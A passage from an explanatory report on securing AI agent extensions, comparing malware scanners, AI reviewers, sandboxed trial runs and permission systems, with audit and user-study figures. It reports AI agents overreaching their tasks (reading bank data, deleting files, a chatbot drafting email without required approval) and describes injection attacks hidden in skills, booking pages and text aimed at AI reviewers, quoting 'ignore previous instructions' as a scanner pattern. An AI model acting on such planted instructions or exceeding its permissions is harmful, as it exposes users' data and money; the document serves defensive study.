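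Closing off outside sources would prevent this, but it would also give the operator the control that an open format was supposed to limit. A milder option is to keep outside sources available but treat them differently, for example by giving unreviewed extensions less access by default. Claude already treats connectors slightly differently depending on its own labels. It shows a reminder before a user connects a Community connector and withholds some display features from it. Once connected, however, its tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the user approves.

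## Whether automated scanners and AI reviewers can check for the user

A user, a registry or an agent's maker can run a scanner on an extension that comes from outside a store. Because a scanner is automatic, it can cover obscure skills that no person will ever open, and repetition does not make it less thorough. But like a human reviewer, it is useful only if it flags dangerous extensions more often than safe ones.

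### How scanners would check calendar-tidy

In signature matching, a scanner calculates a hash of each file and looks it up in a list of known malware. If calendar-tidy's `backup.py` is an exact copy of a script that someone has already reported, the scanner finds it at once and is very unlikely to be wrong. A new script has no match, however harmful it is. VirusTotal (2026) describes an add-on for OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, that can block files this way, but only if the user turns blocking on and VirusTotal has already flagged the exact hash. The add-on never uploads scripts or text files automatically, which protects privacy but means that VirusTotal does not receive a new SKILL.md unless someone chooses to send it.

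Static rules match suspicious patterns in text and code without running the code. One rule might flag any script that sends files to an unfamiliar address, and another might flag phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The first rule would probably flag `backup.py`, whether the address belonged to a thief or to a small, honest backup company. The instruction to follow the steps on a booking page is ordinary English and might not match any rule.

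A language model can read the whole package and analyse how the parts fit together. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read SKILL.md and any scripts or resources it refers to, then summarise what the skill does rather than what it claims to do. For calendar-tidy, a good summary would report that the script sends two weeks of events to an outside server and that the description does not mention this. It could not report what the booking page will contain next month.

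The most thorough method is to run the extension in an isolated environment. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats this trial run as a controlled experiment. Its system first determines what the advertised task requires, which for calendar-tidy would be reading events and proposing new times. It then searches the package for anything that might go further, such as the upload in `backup.py`, and plans a test for it.

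Each test uses two simulated environments. For calendar-tidy, one would hold a made-up calendar and the other the same calendar plus a decoy that the task does not need, such as a file of fake passwords. An agent carries out the same request twice in each environment, once with the skill and once without it. If the calendar leaves the machine only when the skill is enabled, the skill is responsible. If the fake passwords leave too, the script is collecting more than the calendar. The last step is to check whether the task required the action, so that a skill meant to send data does not fail for sending it.

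SkillSentry calls a skill unsafe only if the skill completed the harmful action during a run. If a test never reaches the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved" rather than "safe". Every test takes four runs of an agent instead of one reading of the files. A simulated booking page also cannot show what instructions for the agent the real page will contain.

### Why the same step can be safe or dangerous

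Antivirus software can look for things that legitimate programs seldom do, but legitimate skills do many of them. VirusTotal describes the problem as "Same mechanism, very different intentions". A skill that connects to an online service has to read the user's login token for that service, while a document formatter that reads the same token is probably stealing it. A rule that matches the line of code that reads the token treats both skills the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

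Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MalSkillBench* that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on how its actions relate to its advertised task, not on any single line. The same is true of its instructions, because honest skills also tell the agent what role to play and how to answer. A scanner therefore cannot treat such instructions as evidence of an attack.

Some harmful skills contain nothing that resembles ordinary malware. One of the five that Unit 42 found on ClawHub compared banks and brokerages, and always recommended them through links that earned its publisher a commission. Many honest websites also earn money from such links, but this skill harmed users by presenting an advertisement as their own agent's advice.

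Older security tools work poorly on skills because each was built to check only half of a skill, either its code or its text. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners designed for software packages and six defences designed for prompt injection. Some caught almost every malicious skill by flagging almost every skill. One defence flagged all 3,944 malicious skills in the test and all 4,000 safe ones. Four others raised few false alarms but missed more than 80% of the malicious skills. Pairing a scanner with a defence and flagging anything either one flagged caught more attacks, but it also combined their false alarms.

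### The ClawHub audit

In June 2026, ClawHub was using three scanners. One relied on a language model, another applied static rules, and the third was VirusTotal, which collects results from many security companies. In an audit published in September, Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 listings all three had checked. All three flagged only 446.

To find out which scanners were right, two annotators with seven and five years' experience judged a sample of skills by hand. The audit was limited to skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy, and 276 listings qualified. Xiong and Zhang sampled 180 of these, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. The annotators worked independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills deserved a flag.

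The annotators flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look at, for example about privacy or money, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious. They might well have flagged the approval-shortcut-agent skill from the University of Washington lesson, because it has excessive authority even though its script is harmless.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of flag-worthy skills that the scanner flagged, specificity is the share of acceptable skills it did not flag, and precision is the share of its flags that the annotators agreed with. The score is sensitivity minus the share of acceptable skills flagged, so the score for guessing is again zero.

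| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% | 0.42 |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% | 0.17 |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% | 0.10 |

All three scanners did better than guessing, though VirusTotal did so only slightly. The six people with a security role in Song and colleagues' study scored about 0.34, but they judged different extensions and looked only for malice, so the comparison is loose. Consulting all three scanners would still miss some problems, since about 24% of the skills that none of them flagged deserved a flag. A user who refused anything with at least one flag would give up 39% of the listings and still install some of the skills that worried the annotators.

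These rates describe the 276 eligible listings, less than half a percent of those the scanners covered. Skills were eligible only if they had no new version after the archive ended in March, so the audit leaves out newer and frequently updated ones. ClawHub has also changed its scanners since June. The audit's strength is that it tested verdicts ClawHub had published.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

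The language-model scanner's flags were right about two-thirds of the time because the sample was full of skills that deserved them. By the annotators' standard, about 39% of the eligible listings did. Malicious skills are much rarer, and a scanner's precision depends on how common its target is:

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p))

Here s is sensitivity, q is specificity and p is the share of skills that are malicious. As an illustration, let p be 1% again. Suppose also that the language-model scanner is as good at recognising malice as it was at matching the annotators' flags. Out of 10,000 skills, it would produce these results:

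| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 61 | 39 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,853 | 8,047 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,914 | 8,086 | 10,000 |

About 3% of the scanner's flags are correct (61 of 1,914), and about 0.5% of the skills it passes are malicious. A flagged skill is therefore roughly three times as likely to be malicious as the average skill, and a passed skill is about half as likely. Both results are useful, but neither comes close to establishing whether a particular skill is malicious.

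The scanner may detect more than 61% of outright malware, since the annotators' flags included subtler concerns. It would then miss fewer malicious skills, but its flags would be hardly more reliable, because nearly all of them are on safe skills. Even if it caught all 100 malicious skills, only about 5% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right at its present sensitivity, it could flag no more than about 0.6% of safe skills. In the audit, it flagged 19% of acceptable skills.

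The scanner's flags are more often right during an outbreak, when more skills are malicious. At the 11.9% rate that Koi found on ClawHub in early February, about 31% of its flags would be right, but about 6% of the skills it passed would be malicious. Scanners can also miss familiar attacks. Unit 42 found that ClawHub had given a "Pass" to a supposed trading assistant for Macs that led to password-stealing software, even though its set-up instructions followed the pattern of the February campaign.

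Most browser users heeded malware warnings that were almost always right. Scanner warnings that are wrong 97 times out of 100 are more like the certificate warnings that people learned to click through.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar skills

Other scanners do better than ClawHub's did in June, at least on benchmarks, which are collections of skills already labeled malicious or safe. One benchmark, MalSkillBench, has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 safe ones. Guo and colleagues took 703 of the malicious skills from real attacks and 27 from scanners' own test suites. A language model wrote the other 3,214, which the researchers included only after each passed a check in a monitored environment. The safe skills are among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

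| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Safe skills flagged | Real attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

The scanner Sentry, which used both rules and a language model, had the highest overall score in the study. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 23% of the safe ones.

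VirusTotal's results depend heavily on the choice of test. It does very well on real attacks because 609 of the 703 delivered malware by the same general method, and two accounts had published 81% of them. It caught 99% of those 609 but only 9% of the real attacks that stole credentials. Its very low false-alarm rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the safe skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, it flagged 15% of the skills that the annotators considered acceptable.

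A scanner's published accuracy can be inflated if the scanner helped select the test cases. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk (2026), in *Technical Report*, found that their scanner's most serious checks caught 90% to 100% of 76 confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills at skills.sh. But they had found the 76 by examining skills the scanner had flagged, so it was bound to do well on them. They acknowledge that the result holds only for their hand-picked test set.

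Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, tested how scanners perform on skills from new sources. Their benchmark has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 safe skills. Its 13 sources include MalSkillBench, so the two benchmarks are not independent. The labels are also not always reliable. The researchers excluded 34 skills because the same text was labeled malicious in one source and safe in another.

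Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect malicious skills from the words in them. When the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, the best classifier scored 0.932 out of 1 on a measure that weights malicious and safe skills equally. On skills from sources absent from its training data, it scored 0.665. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the safe ones, up from 9.4%.

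This is probably because each source has its own writing style, subjects and labelling standards. Nearly all the safe skills in the training data for this test came from one source. A classifier can do well on such data by learning what that source's safe skills look like, without learning what makes a skill safe. It then treats unfamiliar safe skills as malicious. One new source contained descriptions of security tools, which naturally mention attacks, and the classifier flagged 293 of that source's 455 safe skills as malicious.

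Three ready-made scanners did no better on the same test. Two flagged about 1% or less of the safe skills but caught at most 2.5% of the malicious ones. The third caught 25% of the malicious skills but flagged 50% of the safe ones, so a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it passed. All three were at a disadvantage because they were given only each skill's main instructions and ran without a language model.

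Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small language model on the same benchmark. They found that catching 99% of malicious skills meant flagging 23% of safe ones when the attacks were of unfamiliar kinds, and 50% when the skills came from unfamiliar sources. They conclude that the main obstacle is too little variety in the safe skills available for training. One of the new sources builds its skills from a template. For example, a safe skill might show the free space on a disk, while the malicious version deletes files. The SkillScreen model flagged all 90 safe skills from this source along with all 90 malicious ones.

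GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, flagged none of those 90 safe skills, because it considered what the commands would do. Its weakness, unlike SkillScreen's, was missing malicious skills. Without any labelled examples, it flagged fewer than 1% of safe skills in both main tests, but it caught only 72% of malicious skills in the first and 43% in the second, which used the unfamiliar sources. With eight labelled examples, it caught 88% and 60%, but false alarms rose to a little over 2%.

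If 1% of skills were malicious, GPT-5.5's flags would be right between a third and a half of the time when it was given no examples. That is far better than 3%, but the estimate is based on about eight false alarms. The reviews cost less than one cent per skill, compared with $10 of a person's time in the earlier calculations. But both GPT-5.5 and SkillScreen read only SKILL.md in these tests, so neither would have detected a theft written into `backup.py`.

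Trial runs can reduce false alarms without missing so many attacks. Li and colleagues report that SkillSentry caught 95% of malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 2% of safe ones. On another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, it caught 96% and flagged 4%, while Cisco's language-model scanner caught 97% and flagged 54%. If 1% of skills were malicious, 19% to 29% of the skills SkillSentry flagged would be malicious. Its developers ran these tests, so a comparison by an outside team on newly published skills would be more convincing.

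### Asking one's own agent

Anyone with an agent already has a language model that can read a skill. Skill Vetter, the ClawHub skill that Zheng and colleagues recommend to non-technical users, gives the agent instructions for doing this. Li and colleagues tested it with OpenClaw. On MalSkillBench it caught 99% of malicious skills and flagged 4% of safe ones, which is about as good as SkillSentry's result. On SkillTrustBench it caught 98% but flagged 49% of safe skills.

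Li and colleagues attribute false alarms like these to legitimate skills that need powerful access, since a reviewer cannot easily confirm from the files alone that such skills are safe. If 1% of skills were malicious, about one in five of Skill Vetter's flags would be correct at its accuracy on the first benchmark, and about one in fifty at its accuracy on the second. Users cannot know which benchmark their next skill will resemble.

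An AI reviewer can also rely too heavily on a skill's documentation. In one case, Skill Vetter passed a skill whose documentation described a safeguard, but when SkillSentry ran the skill, the skill deleted folders without asking the user to confirm. Skill Vetter caught at most 22% of harmful skills that researchers had disguised, while SkillSentry caught at least 76%.

Some attackers write with the reviewer in mind. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills. This is difficult for an AI reviewer because it has to read the attacker's text to judge it, and that text may be addressed to the reviewer. As a precaution, Huang and colleagues told the models they tested that each skill was untrusted.

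The reviewing agent's access also matters. If the agent can send email, a malicious skill may be able to misuse that power during the review, before the user has decided to install anything. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork includes a skill that checks other skills by scanning their files and then trying them out. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Scan Misses 1 Million Malicious Skills* points out that once the agent runs a malicious skill, the harm has probably already happened. SkillSentry avoids this by using an isolated environment with nothing real in it. Most users don't have one, but they can paste the skill's files into a chat with no accounts, files or tools connected. The verdict may still be wrong, but the review can do much less damage.

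An agent may be more useful for answering a factual question than for giving a verdict. For example, the code usually shows where a script sends a user's calendar, and a language model can read it for a beginner who can't. The user can then decide whether they mind, which no scanner can do for them. The benchmarks scored only verdicts, so they did not measure how often such answers are right or whether they improve people's decisions.

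### Verdicts that hand the decision back

The language-model scanner in the ClawHub audit labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and only one "malicious". VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Because ClawHub's announced policy was to leave suspicious skills available, users had to decide what to do about nearly all of these flags, with less information than the scanner had.

Other registries do the same. Tessl's listing for *Analyzing Malware Family Relationships with Malpedia*, a skill that helps security analysts research malware, shows a verdict of "Risky" from Snyk, with the advice "Do not use without reviewing". Tessl gives two findings behind the label, the more serious of which is insecure handling of credentials. A malware analyst can judge whether that matters, but if a calendar skill had the same label, most users would be left with the review they had hoped the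 scanner would do for them.

The security companies also advise users to inspect the files themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider manual review infeasible at the scale of the registries, but they still advise users to screen skills manually as well as scan them. Unit 42 recommends auditing the source line by line and monitoring what the skill connects to after installation.

A flag makes reading a skill more worthwhile. In the 1% illustration, a flagged skill has about a 3.2% chance of being malicious, so a $10 review that catches 29% of attacks breaks even at a potential loss of about $1,080, compared with $3,450 for a skill chosen at random. But returning the decision to the user loses much of the scanner's benefit. A user who refused every flagged skill would avoid 61% of malicious skills, while one who read each flagged skill and caught 29% of the attacks among them would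 avoid only about 18%.

A user who refuses everything flagged gives up 1,853 safe skills to avoid 61 malicious ones. If going without a safe skill costs $50, as in the earlier example, refusing is worthwhile when an attack would cost more than about $1,520. Someone whose agent can reach their savings should therefore refuse a flagged skill, unless they are much better than average at reviewing. A person trying out skills with an empty test account can reasonably ignore the flag.

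Flags are more useful to a specialist who can decide once for everyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces block any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. Their scanner reported such findings in 13.4% of skills. ClawHub gets about 350 new listings a day, so its reviewers would have about 47 skills to check daily. If each review took an hour, ClawHub would need about eight full-time reviewers, compared with sixty to read every new listing. The reviewers would not see the malicious skills that the scanner missed.

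## Whether narrower permissions make the user's decision manageable

Narrower permissions limit the damage an extension can do, even if stores, auditors and scanners fail to detect that it is dangerous. The user decides what the extension may spend, send, delete or read, and software enforces those decisions. Someone installing calendar-tidy would not have to understand `backup.py`. They would only decide whether the skill may read the calendar, change events and send data off the computer. If they refused to let it send anything, the upload would fail, whatever the script contained.

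A user who distrusts the backup could also refuse only that part and still use the tool to tidy up Thursday, so a mistaken refusal would cost less. In the earlier example, mistaken refusals added about $5 to the cost of each review because each mistake lost the user a $50 tool. If each mistake lost only a $5 backup, they would add about 50 cents.

### Declared permissions, isolation and rules

Phone apps have to declare the permissions they need. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests the same for skills. A skill's author would list what it needs, the user would approve the list, and the agent's software would enforce it each time the agent called a tool. The skill format already has an `allowed-tools` field, but it lists tools the agent may use without asking the user and leaves every other tool available.

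Most skill developers leave the field for declaring tools empty. *Beyond Maliciousness* examined listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in the summer of 2026. Of 6,061 skills with readable settings, 770 declared any tools, and 457 of those left out something their files could do. The field also has no term for reading passwords and other credentials. Phone app developers tended to ask for too many permissions, because a phone blocks whatever an app has not requested. Skill developers lose nothing by leaving a capability off the list. These figures come from the study's own scanner, which nobody outside the study has evaluated, but the incentive to under-declare will remain for as long as nothing enforces the list.

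Isolation keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. The Model Context Protocol does not require isolation for servers that run on the user's machine. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that Claude Code can isolate files and network connections, but only if the user turns this on. Isolation would stop `backup.py` from stealing a private login key, but it would not protect the calendar, which the skill needs to read to do its job.

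The agent's software can also check each tool call against the user's rules. When the agent tries to send an email, a program between the agent and the email tool looks up the rule for sending, then allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. If this program follows fixed rules, an instruction hidden in SKILL.md cannot override them.

Permission rules can be quite narrow. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask in ordinary words to give the agent access to July's calendar, and the system drafts a formal permission for the user to check. In Conleash, the system described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), clicking "Always Allow" grants access to a specific set of resources, whereas in an ordinary agent it would unlock the whole tool. In a study of 16 people, participants used the button more often with Conleash than with the ordinary version but granted less access.

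### What commercial agents provide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve reduced the effort required of users, eleven defined their rules formally, and twelve enforced their rules predictably, without relying on a model's judgement, but none did all three.

Other gaps matter more for extensions. Only six of the 21 proposals include third-party tools among the possible attackers, and another six do not define the threats they defend against. Users may learn that a skill is malicious months after installing it, but only six proposals clearly let them change or withdraw a permission they have given.

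Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

| Agent | What users could control | Where control fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, require approval for or block each tool | It sometimes acted without approval when the setting required it |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder and deletion of files in it | Users could not withdraw access within the app from a session that had it |
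| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of every action that needed a permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It could use Gmail through a remote browser without asking |
| Codex | Approval of actions, or an optional AI reviewer | The reviewer covered every tool in a session or none |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who relied on the setting would have wrongly expected to be asked first. The only sure way to prevent unapproved drafts was to block the tool. The products may have changed since then.

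Coding agents offer finer control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that Claude Code has rules to allow, ask about or deny particular commands, folders, web domains and MCP servers, and that Codex combines fixed policies with isolation. But someone has to write those rules in technical terms, and people who can't mostly have to choose between answering many prompts and trusting an AI reviewer.

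### Yan's experiment

In the same paper, Yan tested rules that a beginner could understand. They covered four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, which included sorting an inbox and travelling to an airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. For example, the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Every prompt described the action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

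One group had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For the second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and referring the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four consequences before the day began, then answered any prompts their rules produced.

| | Approve every action | Model filters prompts | Own standing rules |
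|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's statistical model, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model filter, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group.

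The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Their "allow" rules let through only 15 more.

The next table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

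| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model filters prompts | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
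| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The group asked to approve each action did fairly well, refusing 59.6% of the overreach and only 5.9% of the required actions. They scored 0.54 on the scale where guessing scores zero, compared with about 0.34 for the security group in Song and colleagues' study. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but people with no software background could clearly tell wanted actions from unwanted ones when each prompt stated the consequence. Many also had a reasonable excuse for allowing the phone call, which posed little danger. Excluding that call, the group refused 68% of the overreach.

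It is unclear why people who set their own rules approved more. Those who chose "never" got no prompts for that kind of action, so the people who did get prompts were more permissive. This could explain some of the higher approval rates, but not the lower total of blocked actions, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling did not indicate how much they had blocked.

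Participants did not always follow their earlier intentions either. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of these actions. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule was prompted about an overreach action to which they had earlier answered "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

A "never" rule for private information would have stopped both attempts to read private data without blocking anything the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, but participants did not know what the assistant would try. A "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport ride. Rules limited to an amount or a recipient might have been easier to commit to, and Yan suggests that software could propose them after a user gives the same answer several times.

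The experiment has several limits. It simulated a single day, with no real money or private data at stake, and took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after months of prompts. It also had a single author. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. Without them, that group has only 16 people, but the gap between it and the group that approved everything is slightly larger, at 25 points.

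The most important limit on applying these findings to extensions is that none of those tested was malicious. The assistant overreached on its own, and every prompt described its actions truthfully. Yan had also assigned each action to the correct category in advance. A working system would have to do this itself, probably from tool names and descriptions that a stranger wrote. Yan built a classifier to do this and tested it on 120 tools. With a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered. Those tools had ordinary descriptions, and an attacker could write one to mislead the classifier.

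### Predicting the user's answer

If people will not commit to rules, software could try to learn their preferences from earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read requests such as booking a flight and decided which data the assistant could share with each tool. They answered yes or no, and could make the answer permanent or choose to be asked again next time.

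The researchers then built a system to predict the permanent answers. A language model received some of a person's earlier decisions, details such as age and trust in AI, and predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The system was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers counted only its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so users would still have to decide the rest.

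For comparison with those figures, a system that always allowed sharing would have been right about 69% of the time, because about 69% of the permanent answers allowed it. The researchers' system did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had no history of a person's decisions. With answers about one to four requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%, which is better than always allowing sharing.

The system was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data. It predicted decisions about payment details correctly only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld data that people were willing to share. Withholding data is the safer mistake, but it would interrupt a purchase. Across all types of data, the system would have shared 15.2% of the items people had said never to share.

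The test also left out every answer in which a participant asked to be prompted again. Participants gave a permanent answer to fewer than half the requests for data that a task needed, so the system learned from cases in which people had made up their minds, while Yan's participants were mostly undecided.

A more basic problem is that accurately predicting a user's decision can reproduce a bad one. Participants in Wu, Yang and colleagues' study agreed to share data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed a task needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly recognised that the task did not need it. A malicious extension would try to make its requests look necessary, and a system that had learned from people's past approvals would probably approve them too. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as settled preferences, because the approvals may come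 from fatigue.

People may also be reluctant to let a model decide. When participants in *Options, Not Clicks* chose between Conleash, which would have asked the user, and a model's judgement, all 16 chose Conleash. That shows what they preferred, but Yan's results show that people do not always refuse when asked.

### Harm within the permitted limits

An extension can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, measured how much this matters. They listed the permissions that each of 50 safe skills needed. Three coding agents then ran versions of those skills that contained a harmful instruction, either disguised as part of the work or inserted bluntly. The agents ran every version with and without software that enforced the permission lists.

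| | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Blunt attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

Enforcing the permission lists cut the number of successful attacks by nearly half. In one case, a skill for editing documents contained an instruction to run a backup script that would have sent the document to an attacker. The software detected that the script would post data to the web, an action not on the skill's list, and blocked it. All the tasks that failed because of enforcement were on Codex, where the lists sometimes left out permissions that the work required.

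Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. One instructed an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", which the software allowed because the skill had permission to send email. Another replaced politically sensitive words in a document. This used the same access as any other edit, so no list of permissions could block it and still allow good edits. Permission limits would also allow Unit 42's financial skill, which recommended companies that paid its publisher, because the skill was meant to give advice.

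The test probably understates what enforcement can do, because the researchers automatically approved every request on a skill's list, whereas a real user might have refused some. But it probably also overstates the protection, because the researchers wrote the lists themselves, based on the safe versions. An attacker who publishes a new skill writes its list too, and can ask for everything the attack needs.

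Tighter limits would stop some of these attacks. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting a skill to particular web addresses, much as *RuntimeTickets* proposes fixing who may receive data. An email skill could then reply to the user's contacts but not forward the inbox to a stranger. But someone would have to choose the permitted addresses.

### Which decisions users can make

People do best when a prompt names a consequence they recognise and the action is plainly outside the task. In all three of Yan's groups, participants approved the public post about the trip less often than any other overreach. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software professionals, 56% said they would never give an agent administrator access to the computer, and 62% would never give it sensitive data. An agent could block administrator access by default, since very few extensions for ordinary users should need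 it.

Broad rules about data are harder to apply. In the same survey, 59% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information, but a calendar assistant needs some of that information to work. These respondents would have to break their rule or go without the assistant. "This skill may read next week's events" is easier to judge than "This skill may access personal information".

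People are too relaxed about granting read access. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission if it was read-only, and Yan's participants approved reading private messages more often than posting in public. This preference makes sense if the concern is agent error, since an agent cannot damage a file by reading it. But an attacker can steal a file with only read access and some way to send it out.

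An install dialog could warn users about combinations of capabilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that 70% of listings had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands, but only 10% combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A warning limited to that combination would appear for one listing in ten, so users would be less likely to get used to it. Most of the flagged listings would still be harmless, and the user would need to know where the data was going.

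Users also struggle to judge whether an extension needs what it asks for, especially if its author supplies the explanation. The agent's software can make this easier by showing facts that the author cannot change. For calendar-tidy, the prompt might be "Send the next 14 days of events, including guests' names, to a company you have not used before?" A lawyer with client names in the calendar could answer that without reading any code, and anyone unsure could refuse and lose only the backup. The answer protects users only if the software identifies the destination correctly and blocks the upload when they say no.
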